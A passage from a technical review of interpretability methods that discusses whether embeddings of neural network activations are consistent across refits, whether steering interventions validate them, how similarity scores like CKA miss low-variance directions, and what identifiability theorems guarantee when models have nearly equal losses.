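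Luck is one reason for this. If someone tries 100 equally good settings and each measured score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best score will be about 0.05 too high on average.

The other reason is that the most consistent embedding may be incomplete. Suppose two axes carry equal variance, but the first repeats across runs with an R² of 0.98 and the second with an R² of 0.60. The two-dimensional embedding scores 0.79. Dropping the second axis raises the score to 0.98, even though that axis may represent something real that is harder to estimate.

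To keep luck from inflating the score, a researcher can choose the settings on one set of data, fix them, and compute the score on fresh data. This is awkward with four rats, because choosing the settings on two of them leaves a single pair for the test. It is much easier with language models, where the test can use new texts and new seeds. But an embedding that leaves out a difficult axis will probably score well on the new data too. Detecting the omission requires a second measure, such as how much can be decoded from the embedding.

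Schneider and colleagues used a second measure, decoding performance, to choose most settings when they compared training on each animal separately with training on all of them together. For the rats, they recorded consistency when the position error for the first rat fell below 7 centimetres. This avoids selecting on the consistency score itself. Joint training gave more consistent embeddings (p = 0.024), but it also draws positive pairs from different animals, which directly pulls their embeddings together, so the higher agreement is partly a result of the training objective.

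### The case for putting consistency first

Those who want to prioritise consistency can accept all of this. They argue that findings which change with every run cannot accumulate, whatever other tests they pass.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this argument about sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers put a lot of work into interpreting each direction. If the next run learns different directions, they have to start again, and nobody else can replicate or build on the results. To measure agreement, Song and colleagues match the directions in two dictionaries one to one and average the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. In the conference version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), TopK autoencoders,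 which allow only a fixed number of active directions per sample, scored about 0.80 on activations from Pythia-160M, with settings chosen to maximise this score. They also tested the measure on artificial data with known directions. With a dictionary of the right size, TopK autoencoders matched the true directions with a score of 0.97 and standard ones with 0.63, and agreement between runs followed the same trend for both types. With a dictionary twice as large as necessary, the match with the true directions was still 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77, because different runs represented the same true directions with different learned ones.

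The argument about accumulation applies equally to low-dimensional embeddings. If one group describes a ring and another group's refit has no ring, neither can build on the other's work. The score can't be used here, because it compares individual directions, and two equivalent embeddings may have completely different axes. The regression R² replaces it. The test with known directions would have to be repeated for each embedding method, since a result about sparse dictionaries doesn't establish that agreement correlates with correctness for CEBRA or an autoencoder.

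The oversized dictionary also suggests that low agreement does not necessarily mean an embedding is wrong. An embedding with more dimensions than it needs may contain the right structure in every run and still get a mediocre score because the spare dimensions differ, so it helps to check where runs disagree. In Pythia-160M, the rarest directions had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. An embedding of ordinary text could likewise place common inputs consistently and rare ones almost arbitrarily, and a single average would hide this.

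Song and colleagues say explicitly that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness, since even a highly consistent dictionary can lead to plausible but wrong explanations. They still want researchers to report consistency routinely, and this seems right for embeddings too. Consistency is fairly easy to measure, and a low score can keep researchers from interpreting a result that arose by chance in one run.

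### Stability within one representation

All the tests so far require at least two fits. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) instead measures how stable a single representation is. Its method, Shesha, splits the coordinates into two groups, computes the distances between samples from each group separately, and correlates the two sets of distances. A high correlation means many coordinates carry the same geometry. A second version splits the samples instead of the coordinates.

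Raju used Shesha to measure the stability of 2,463 configurations of encoders for text, images, biological data and other domains, and CKA to measure their similarity to a reference representation. The overall correlation between stability and similarity was −0.01, and Raju concludes that they are distinct properties. But the correlation was +0.76 for configurations made with random projections or added noise and −0.47 for those compressed with PCA, so the overall figure depends on how many configurations of each kind the study included. The finding that PCA can preserve CKA similarity while reducing stability is more useful, because PCA is a common first step.

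Splitting the coordinates makes sense for representations with hundreds of dimensions, but not for a plot with two or three. If a noiseless ring in two dimensions is split with one coordinate in each group, the squared distances along the two axes have a correlation of −0.2, so a flawless embedding gets a negative score. Rotating the embedding can also change the score, though it should make no difference. For activation embeddings, it is better to resample the data, refit the encoder on each part, and compare the embeddings on samples held out from both fits.

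Raju also tested whether stability predicts how well one can steer a representation, meaning change a classifier's decision by adding a vector to the embedding. On artificial sentiment data, Shesha without labels was a good predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. On two real language tasks, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.35, and neither was statistically significant. A version that used the task's labels reached correlations between 0.89 and 0.96 across the experiments, so on the real tasks stability was useful for predicting steering only when the measure took the labels into account. When Raju shuffled the labels, this version's stability scores fell to about zero.

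## The view that embeddings must be tested by intervention

Suppose an embedding of a language model's activations arranges the days of the week in a ring, and every refit returns the same ring. The model may still not use the ring, because some other part of the activation might determine which day it names. On the third view, the embedding explains the model's behaviour only if moving an activation from Tuesday's place on the ring to Friday's changes the answer from Tuesday to Friday. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, in which a pattern of activity represents something if researchers can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way.

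### How the test works

The researcher first chooses a move in the embedding, from z to z\*, and writes down what should happen to the output. The next step is to find an activation h\* whose embedding is z\*. With PCA this is easy. If the rows of the matrix P are the retained axes, then

h\* = h + P⁺(z\* − Ph)

where P⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of P, which is just its transpose here because PCA axes are perpendicular and have length 1. The formula changes the part of h that the embedding shows and leaves the rest alone.

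A nonlinear encoder makes this step much harder. If it compresses 1,024 numbers to 3, a huge number of activations share each embedding, and the encoder gives no reason to prefer one of them. An autoencoder's decoder supplies one candidate, but inserting it overwrites everything in h that the embedding left out. CEBRA has no decoder, but the researcher can compute the Jacobian J, the matrix of the encoder's partial derivatives at h. The smallest change in activation that produces a small move Δz is J⁺Δz, where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. A longer move takes many such steps.

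Refits that agree perfectly can still lead to different interventions. Suppose that two coordinates of the activation, a and b, always have the same value on natural text. If one encoder outputs a and the other outputs b, their embeddings are identical there, so R² is 1. But the smallest change to the activation that moves the first embedding is a change to a, and for the second it is a change to b. If the rest of the network depends only on a, only the first intervention affects the output.

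The researcher inserts h\* at the layer it came from, lets the remaining layers run, and records the probabilities of the possible answers over many prompts. They then repeat this with random moves of the same length in activation space, because any large enough move will disturb the output. The embedding passes if its moves produce the predicted answer much more often than the random ones do. A stricter comparison uses the difference between two real activations from unrelated prompts, scaled to the same length, because this is more like natural variation.

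### Steering along a ring of weekdays

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports a positive result from intervening on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 dimensions with PCA, averaged them for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then took activations from 50 points along the curve between one day and another and inserted them into 16 prompts.

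Along the curve, the probability passed from day to day in calendar order. Along a straight line between the same endpoints, it jumped between days that are not adjacent. The outputs' total deviation from those the model gives without intervention was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. This comparison is more demanding than one with a random move, because both paths start and end in the same place. The researchers also worked in the reverse direction, searching for activations that would make the output change day by day. The path they found resembled the curve (R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line).

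The researchers had supplied the labels and the order of the days when they fitted the curve. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, tried to do without this information, and their results show how much steering depends on mapping the move back. They used the instruction-tuned version of the same model and the formula given above for PCA. The labelled curve and the straight line each made the target day the top answer for only 29% of pairs. None of the 22 encoder runs they tried in the 64-dimensional space, on weekdays and months, steered better than the straight line.

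An encoder that they trained on the full 4,096 dimensions, using distances between the model's outputs, reached the target for 76% of pairs. As they point out, the comparison is uneven, because this method replaces the whole activation while the PCA formula leaves 4,032 dimensions unchanged. Those dimensions may still carry the original answer. An intervention can therefore fail because it changes too little of the activation, even if the embedding is sound.

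### A close linear match that failed in use

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested whether one model can use another's activations. They fitted a linear map from a layer of Pythia-160M to a layer about two-thirds of the way through Pythia-410M. The two models split text into the same tokens, so every translated activation had an exact counterpart. The match looked excellent. With all vectors rescaled to length 1, the average cosine similarity between translated and real activations was 0.97 across seeds, and R² was 0.88.

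They then gave both models 396 questions that require combining several facts from a passage, and inserted the translated activations into the receiver. They counted an answer as correct if the output contained the right word or phrase.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No insertion | 8.84% |
| Receiver's own activations, reinserted | 8.84% |
| Sender's written notes in place of the passage | 8.33% |
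| Own activations plus 0.01 times the translated ones | 9.26% |
| Partial replacement, strength 0.30 | 4.88% |
| Full replacement | 0.25% |
| Full replacement, rescaled to the receiver's usual length | 0.76% |
| Translated activations from a different question (383 questions) | 0.52% |
| Random vectors of the receiver's usual length | 0.00% |
| Zeros | 0.25% |

Reinserting the receiver's own activations changed nothing, which rules out a fault in the insertion code. Adding a little of the translated activations produced a small gain, but this could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to +1.26 percentage points. Fully replacing the receiver's activations with the translated ones left it unable to answer.

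Part of the problem was that Zhang and Xin had trained the map on vectors of length 1, so the translated activations had an average length of about 0.85, compared with 68.70 for the receiver's own. Correcting the length recovered only half a percentage point, and Zhang and Xin attribute most of the remaining loss to errors in direction or distribution. They conclude that a map can fit the receiver's activations closely without producing anything the receiver can use, and suggest training future maps on the receiver's performance instead. A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an angle of about 13 degrees, which is an error of about 16 units at a length of 68.70, and it does not show whether that error falls on directions that affect the receiver's performance.

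The lack of improvement is weak evidence by itself, because the sender may have had nothing useful to add. The receiver had already read the whole passage, and even the sender's written notes did not help it. The damage from full replacement is stronger evidence, because an accurate translation should have left the receiver's score of 8.84% roughly intact. Zhang and Xin also ran a control with activations from a different question, and they take the result as a sign that correctly paired activations carry information about their own question. However, the two scores, 0.76% and 0.52%, differ by about one question per run. They limit their conclusion to this pair of models, this layer and this task, on which the receiver rarely succeeded to begin with.

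### Directions with little variance

A close match can fail because most similarity scores weight directions by their variance, and a network may not. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first follows the topic of the text and has a variance of 100. The second is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and has a variance of 1. The next layer ignores the first and answers yes or no according to the second.

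Suppose that a translated copy reproduces the first coordinate exactly but fills the second with random signs. R² is about 0.99, and linear CKA is about 0.9999. If we insert the copy into the network, the network answers correctly half the time, no better than chance. Changing the first coordinate by 10 units has no effect on the answer, while changing the second by 2 units in the right direction reverses it. A one-dimensional PCA embedding of this layer would keep 99% of the variance and be identical on every refit, but it would contain no information about the answers.

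Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived how this works in general. If λₖ is the variance along principal component k, replacing that component with noise of equal variance gives approximately

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ² and Procrustes correlation ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σλᵢ

The squares explain why CKA hardly reacts to the loss of a minor component.

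Trained networks do have such components. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to classify two features of its input perfectly on new data, an easy one (a simple linear function) and a hard one (highly nonlinear). In its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%, so the leading principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost nothing for the hard one. RSA was also misleading, because a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

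The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it. Another cause is that a nonlinear feature can have several representations that are not linearly equivalent, so networks that compute the same thing may represent it differently. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments, suggests that the most interesting signals in brains may likewise be in low-variance components that regression and RSA tend to neglect.

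Some scores are affected more than others. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) took ten copies of the language model BERT, trained from different starting weights, and deleted between 0 and 767 of the smallest principal components from their activations. It then tested whether representations that were less similar to the best one, according to each score, were also worse for classifying the sentiment of sentences. PWCCA tracked classification performance most closely, followed by Procrustes, with CKA far behind.

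### Similar activations, different functions

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how far function and representation can vary independently in a network with two linear layers. The first layer turns an input x into hidden activations W₁x, and the second turns these into the output W₂W₁x. The second layer can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden activations, and regression already allows for such maps.

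Two networks with identical outputs can have hidden activations that no linear map relates, because the first layer can pass on information that the task does not require, as long as the second layer discards it or cancels it out. Regression cannot correct for this kind of difference. Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden activations but different outputs if they share W₁ and differ in W₂.

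In simulations, R² depended less on whether two networks computed the same function than on how much extra information their hidden layers carried. A layer that preserves nearly everything about the input can predict almost any other network's hidden layer, even if the two networks compute different functions. Braun and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's predicted class for any image in the training set.

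We should not expect ordinary training to produce arbitrary patterns of similarity between inputs. Braun and colleagues proved that, among equally accurate linear solutions, those least sensitive to noise in the weights all have the same pattern, which the training data determine. Requiring resistance to input noise or accuracy on new data does not guarantee a shared pattern. Separately trained networks may therefore agree because training favours solutions that tolerate small errors in the weights. This gives the agreement some meaning, but it is still not evidence that the networks compute the same function.

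Cloos and colleagues tested similarity scores by optimising random numbers to resemble recordings from monkeys' brains. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots on a screen. Scores from both CKA and ordinary linear regression could come close to 1 while the artificial data still revealed less than the real recordings about which of the two the monkey was attending to. Cross-validation and regularisation did not reliably fix this for regression. No single threshold for a good score applied to all the recordings. On a scale derived from the Procrustes correlation, about 0.5 was enough to match most of the task information in one set of recordings, but another required more than 0.8. Numbers optimised in this way are unlike anything a network learns, so the experiment shows that data can score highly while lacking task information, but not how often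 this happens.

A low similarity score can also mislead. Stitching means connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a fitted map. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports stitched networks that performed well even though CKA between the mapped and original activations had dropped considerably. It also notes that rotating the mapped activations leaves CKA unchanged but usually ruins performance, because the later layers depend on a particular orientation. These results support Zhang and Xin's suggestion to train the map on performance. However, a map trained this way may produce the right answer from the later layers in an unnatural way, which is the main objection to interventions in general.

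### When the intervention misleads

An intervention puts the network in a state that it might never reach by itself. For example, if activations lie on a ring of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is well outside the ring. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common intervention methods and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution.

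They constructed a small example in which such a move gives the right result for the wrong reason. A layer has four numbers. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Three units in the next layer each compute a weighted sum of these numbers and output zero if it is negative. The network chooses A if the units' total output is positive. On natural inputs, only the first two units are active, because the third adds the first two numbers and subtracts the last two, and the result is never above zero.

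A researcher might try to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5 and the other two output zero, so the network chooses A. The intervention has the predicted effect, but only through a unit that the network does not normally use to recognise A.

An unnatural activation is harmless if it differs from natural ones only in directions that later layers ignore. But a change that seems harmless on one set of prompts may alter the answer on others, and nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues propose training interventions to produce activations close to the average of natural ones that have the intended properties. On artificial data, this reduced a measure of the distance between intervened and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without loss of accuracy.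 They caution that it lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

This objection also applies to the Pythia experiment. Inserting zeros did as much damage as inserting the translated activations, so the low scores don't show whether the translation lacks the important information or is too far from the activations the receiver normally processes.

Interactions between parts of a network also complicate intervention tests. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, warn of hidden interaction effects in activation patching, the standard technique of swapping in activations from another run to see which components are responsible for a behaviour. In the simple case of redundancy, either of two components is enough to produce an answer, so changing one alone has no effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. An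 embedding that covers only one of them would fail the intervention test even though it represents something the network uses.

### Embeddings as descriptions

A different reply is that many embeddings don't need to pass the test, because nobody is making a causal claim about them. When Schneider and colleagues decoded a rat's position to within about 5 centimetres, they showed that the recorded neurons carry information about position, whether or not the rat's brain uses it. An embedding can also help a researcher notice that a model treats two kinds of prompt differently, or flag inputs whose activations look unusual. Accuracy on new data is the right test for such uses.

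Despite their criticism, Lampinen and colleagues agree that researchers can learn a lot from representations. Problems arise when researchers treat a description as an explanation, for instance by going from "the activations form a ring" to "the model calculates with the ring". Descriptions can also leave things out. In the network that learned an easy and a hard feature, a plot of the leading principal components would correctly show the easy one, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had not learned the hard one.

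## Whether the theorem holds for networks as they are trained

The linear identifiability theorem requires two models to give exactly the same probabilities. Separately trained models never do, because each stops a little short of the best possible loss in a different way. Nielsen and colleagues proved that models with almost the same probabilities need not have almost the same embeddings, at least by the usual measure of closeness.

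### Nearly equal probabilities, different embeddings

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two models with probabilities p and p′, it is the average over inputs x of

Σ_y p(y|x) log [ p(y|x) / p′(y|x) ]

and it is zero only if the models agree on every input. Ordinary training reduces the same quantity, because a classifier's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly the KL divergence from the true probabilities to its own.

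In a small example of what can go wrong, a model has two-dimensional embeddings and four classes, A, B, C and D. It places the classes in that order at the four compass points of a circle of radius 1, and gives each class an output vector of length ρ in the same direction as its embedding. A second model does the same but in the order A, C, B, D. This is the ring with its arcs rejoined in the wrong order, and no linear map takes one model's embeddings to the other's. The R² between the two embeddings is 0.5.

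For an input of class A, both models have a dot product of ρ with A, 0 with the two neighbouring classes and −ρ with the class opposite. With ρ = 10, both give A a probability of 0.9999. But the first model gives B a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and C about 1 in 500 million, and the second model swaps these two probabilities. Their log-odds between B and C are therefore +10 and −10. The KL divergence between the models is still only 0.0005, because it multiplies each difference in log-probability by the probability itself. With ρ = 3, it is 0.13. The R² is 0.5 in both cases, because changing ρ does not move the embeddings.

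Nielsen and colleagues proved the general result for any model with at least two dimensions and more labels than dimensions. They permute the clusters of embeddings together with their output vectors, then let the output vectors grow. The log-probabilities of unlikely labels can then differ between the original and permuted models by an amount proportional to ρ, but the probabilities shrink exponentially, so the KL divergence tends to zero. They also measured this effect in two dimensions, with output vectors spaced evenly around a circle and a permutation that left almost no linear relation between the embeddings.

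| Length of output vectors (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The mean canonical correlation is the average of the correlations that CCA finds, without squaring.

If every input has only one correct label, the losses of both models also tend to zero as ρ grows. Two classifiers can therefore have losses arbitrarily close to zero and still arrange their classes differently. This does not contradict the exact theorem, because the models' probabilities differ at every finite ρ, but it shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail completely when the probabilities differ only slightly. Nielsen and colleagues built these pairs by hand, so the proof doesn't show that training produces them.

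### Ten networks trained on the same photographs

Nielsen and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-18 with two-dimensional embeddings from ten seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The images of each class formed a cluster. In one network, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". These two networks had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

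Some of the arrangement was the same in all ten networks, with "automobile" next to "truck" and "cat" next to "dog". "Airplane" and "bird" were neighbours in five networks, and "frog" lay between them in four others. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separating similar classes would hurt performance, but that the other classes can go in several equally good places.

The experiment illustrates the theorem less well than it first appears to. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, higher than in any row of the table above, so their probabilities were not close. The experiment shows instead that networks with nearly equal losses can assign very different probabilities. The practical consequence is the same for someone who refits an encoder and looks only at the loss.

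Having only two dimensions probably also makes the problem worse. Ten clusters in a plane cannot all be next to one another. In nine dimensions, they can all be equally far apart, in which case exchanging two of them is a reflection, which a linear map can undo. Many activation embeddings have only two or a few dimensions, although most classifiers have far more.

### Distances that limit the disagreement

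The KL divergence fails because it almost ignores unlikely labels, whereas the proof of the theorem uses the log-odds of all the labels it selects, however unlikely they are. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined another distance between models, the log-likelihood variance distance, which counts unlikely labels fully. Choose a pivot label y₀, and let s_y be the standard deviation, over inputs, of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x). Let s′_y be the same for the second model. The main term of the distance is the largest value, over labels y, of

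SD_x [ log p(y|x) / s_y − log p′(y|x) / s′_y ]

where SD_x is the standard deviation over inputs. Dividing by s_y and s′_y puts the two models on the same scale. The full distance is the maximum of this term and several others: the same expression with the pivot's log-probabilities in place of y's, a counterpart that exchanges the roles of inputs and labels, and the differences in scale between the models, which get a very small weight.

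Nielsen and colleagues proved that if this distance is at most ε and the embeddings have M dimensions, then

1 − (PLS-SVD similarity) ≤ 2Mε

provided a somewhat stricter form of the diversity condition holds. For the hand-built pairs in the table, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence collapsed, so it detects exactly the kind of difference that the KL divergence misses.

The similarity can't be negative, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.016 for 32. This requirement is severe because the definitions imply that the log-odds of each label used must then correlate between the two models at more than 1 − 1/(2M²), which is 0.875 for two dimensions and 0.9995 for 32. The two CIFAR-10 networks had a distance of about 1.55, so the bound gives no guarantee for them.

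The bound is also loose. When Nielsen and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of a hand-built two-dimensional model until the distance reached 0.25, the dissimilarity never exceeded 0.1, although the bound allowed values up to 1. They expect someone can find a tighter bound. For now, a model pair that fails the test may still have similar embeddings.

A simpler distance appears in a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. A model's logits are the dot products f(x)·g(y) before they become probabilities, here shifted so that they sum to zero for each input. The squared logit distance d² is the average over inputs of the squared difference between the two models' lists of logits. The follow-up proves that

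mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ)

where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. The smaller μ is, the less it costs to get that direction wrong, and the weaker the guarantee. In the example with four classes, d is ρ√2, so it rises from 4.2 to 14.1 as ρ goes from 3 to 10, while the KL divergence falls. The bound is exactly 0 at every ρ, which rightly promises nothing.

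A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if neither model ever gives any label a probability below some τ (with τ less than 1/3). In that case

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

but the factor is enormous. With ten classes and a smallest probability of 0.001, it is about 190,000. A language model with 50,000 tokens must give some token a probability of 1/50,000 or less, which makes the factor at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues also show that the dependence on τ is close to the best possible, so a cleverer proof would not help much. In practice, then, a good match in KL divergence guarantees almost nothing about the embeddings.

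### Wider networks agree more

Training is more likely to reach some low-loss models than others, and some of its biases may favour models with similar embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues tested the effect of network width on artificial data. They drew 20,000 points in the plane, divided the plane into wedges, and assigned each pair of opposite wedges to one class. For each setting, they trained networks from 20 seeds, with three layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units and two-dimensional embeddings, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%.

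As the networks became wider, the log-likelihood variance distance between seeds fell, as did its spread, and their embeddings became more similar. This happened with 4, 6, 10 and 18 classes. Similarity rose as the distance fell, even where the distance was too large for the bound to be informative.

Accuracy may explain part of the trend. With four classes, nearly every network passed the 90% threshold at every width. With 18 classes, only 10 of the 20 networks passed at a width of 64, compared with 19 at a width of 256, and the narrow networks that passed may have only just done so. Wider networks may agree because they solve the task better, or because width itself leads them to the same solution. Roeder and colleagues had already reported that representations come closer to linear equivalence as models and datasets grow. Someone fitting a small encoder to activations can at least easily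 try a wider one.

### Copying a model through its probabilities

The 2026 follow-up also directly compares how different losses affect embeddings. In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained "teacher". Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher, and others to minimise the absolute or squared difference in logits. They used five teachers per dataset and five students of each type per teacher. One dataset was artificial, with seven classes and two-dimensional embeddings. Another was CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 50-dimensional embeddings.

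| Data | What the student matched | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Probabilities (KL) | 0.999 | 0.580 |
| Artificial | Logits, absolute difference | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Artificial | Logits, squared difference | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities (KL) | 0.480 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits, absolute difference | 0.492 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits, squared difference | 0.493 | 0.763 |

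On the artificial data, the accuracy is identical, and only the embeddings reveal that the first student differs from its teacher.

The difference also affected what could be read from the embeddings. A third dataset contained artificial bird pictures in 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The teachers had learned both the classes and the attributes. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities classified the birds well, but a linear classifier recovered the attributes from their embeddings with an accuracy close to the 3% expected by chance. For students that matched the logits by absolute difference, this accuracy was 17 percentage points below the teacher's. Someone who studied the first kind of student would have concluded that the network contained no usable information about crest colour, although its teacher contained such information.

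On the artificial data and the birds, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. The students trained on KL divergence had evidently not reached the optimum, so part of the gap is due to slow training, not to the fact that KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely labels. Slow training is also a concern for anyone who refits an encoder, because the contrastive loss is of the same type and training on it also stops early.

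Matching logits does not solve the problem with refits. The true logits are unknown, so a researcher could only train the second encoder to match the first encoder's logits. The two would then agree because one was trained to copy the other, which would not show that independent fits find the same embedding.

### Layers before the last

All these results concern the last layer. The theorem that Nelson and colleagues proved for autoencoders also covers the earlier layers of other networks. Split a network into a first part f, which produces the representation, and a second part g, which turns it into the output. Suppose that g changes the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. If two trained networks give identical outputs, their representations match after a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

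ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

for any sample. Δ is the diameter of the representation, meaning the largest distance between two of its points, and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

In the proof, the networks have the same output, so g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)). If g′ never sends two points to the same output, it has an inverse, and applying g and then that inverse maps the first representation to the second. Each step changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the two together change them by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². A map that nearly preserves all distances must be close to one that preserves them exactly, and only rigid motions do that. The constant c comes from a 2001 theorem by Pekka Alestalo and colleagues that bounds how far the map can be from a rigid motion.

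For three dimensions, c is about 18.8. The bound is smaller than the diameter of the embedding only if L is below about 0.0014, which means the second part of the network may stretch or shrink local distances by no more than 0.14%. At 1%, the permitted error is already 2.7 times the diameter, so the bound rules out nothing. Nelson and colleagues point out that weight decay, residual connections and other common techniques push networks towards preserving distances. This makes the qualitative result plausible for real networks, but the bound is useful only if they preserve distances almost perfectly.

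The theorem also makes the demanding assumption that the representation is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This rules out rings, separate clusters and the surface of the sphere on which CEBRA places its embeddings. The assumption matters because a circle can be bent into a flat oval of the same length without changing the distance between neighbouring points along the curve, yet no rigid motion turns one into the other.

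The later layers must also not discard any information, because g has no inverse if they do. A language model meets this condition only if everything a middle layer represents about the text can still be recovered from the last layer. The last layers of two optimal language models agree only up to a linear map, which may stretch distances. That stretch has to be counted as part of L, or the earlier layers may also agree only up to a stretch.

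Finally, the theorem assumes that both networks have reached the optimum and produce the same output. Its error term comes only from the distortion in g, so it does not account for imperfect training. Nielsen and colleagues relax the assumption of equal outputs but cover only the last layer. Neither result covers a middle layer in two networks whose outputs are similar but not identical, which is the usual situation when someone retrains a source model.

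### The autoencoder test

Nelson and colleagues tested their prediction on MNIST images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders that compress each image to two numbers. To control how much the decoder distorts distances, they made its weight matrices orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices preserve distances, so only the activation function could distort them. This function leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a "leak" α. The network is linear when α = 1, and the function sets negative values to zero when α = 0. Three layers can distort distances by a factor of at most 1/α³, which is 1.4 for a leak of 0.9 and 64 for a leak of 0.25.

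They trained pairs of autoencoders with six leak values and ten seeds, for 60 runs in total, and dropped 11 in which reconstruction was unusually poor. They then aligned the two embeddings in each pair with the best rigid motion and measured the remaining error. The less the decoder distorted distances, the smaller this error was, as the theorem predicts. This did not require the autoencoders to reconstruct the images well.

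This supports the direction of the prediction more than the formula. Nelson and colleagues fitted a curve of roughly the predicted shape, but with two free parameters. Their main analysis used the average distortion, whereas the theorem requires the maximum, though using the maximum gave a similar trend. At a leak of 0.9, the limit of 1.4 on the distortion is far too high for the theorem to guarantee anything. At a leak of 1, the best autoencoder of this kind is equivalent to PCA, so one would expect agreement up to a rotation anyway.

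They also checked whether swapped clusters, as in the CIFAR-10 networks, could explain the disagreement. They trained separate autoencoders for each digit, so there were no classes to swap, and saw the same pattern in 175 runs. In this experiment, at least, the embeddings disagreed because the decoders could undo different bends.

### What equal losses say about a contrastive encoder

In a contrastive encoder with embeddings of length 1, the temperature plays the role of ρ. Dividing the dot products by a temperature of 0.1 has the same effect as using output vectors of length 10. If the first model in the four-class example describes the pairing of samples perfectly, the second model, with its classes in the wrong order, has a higher expected loss, and the difference is the KL divergence between the two. At a temperature of 1, the difference is 0.12, which an analyst might notice. At 0.1,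 it is 0.0005, which can easily disappear in the noise from random batches. The temperatures that Schneider and colleagues tried on the rat data span both cases.

The risk depends on the pairing rule. When a rat runs along a track, positions on either side of any cut in the ring often form positive pairs. An encoder that rejoined the arcs in the wrong order would separate these pairs and increase the loss. This may be why the temperature had little effect on consistency in the rat data. When the labels are categories, there are no positive pairs between clusters, so the loss may hardly depend on which clusters are next to each other.

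Text can fall into the second case. Harrasse and colleagues pair neighbouring sentences of the same solution, so the loss constrains the path through each solution much more than the relative positions of different problems. Two refits could give every solution the same path but place the geometry problems next to algebra in one embedding and next to probability in the other. A claim about the shape of a solution might therefore hold after a refit even if a claim about which problems the model represents as similar does not.

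Equal losses therefore do not guarantee equal embeddings, so an analyst has to measure the agreement on matched samples. The pivot comparison from the section on the theorem is also more informative than the losses, provided it includes partners to which both encoders give a very low probability. When the losses match but the R² is low, it helps to fit a separate linear map within each cluster or solution and test it on held-out samples. If these maps fit well, the refits have probably learned the same local structure but arranged the pieces differently. If they also fit poorly, the structure within the pieces differs too, and more training or a wider encoder may be worth trying before anyone interprets either plot.

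## Whether the labels or the activations produce the agreement

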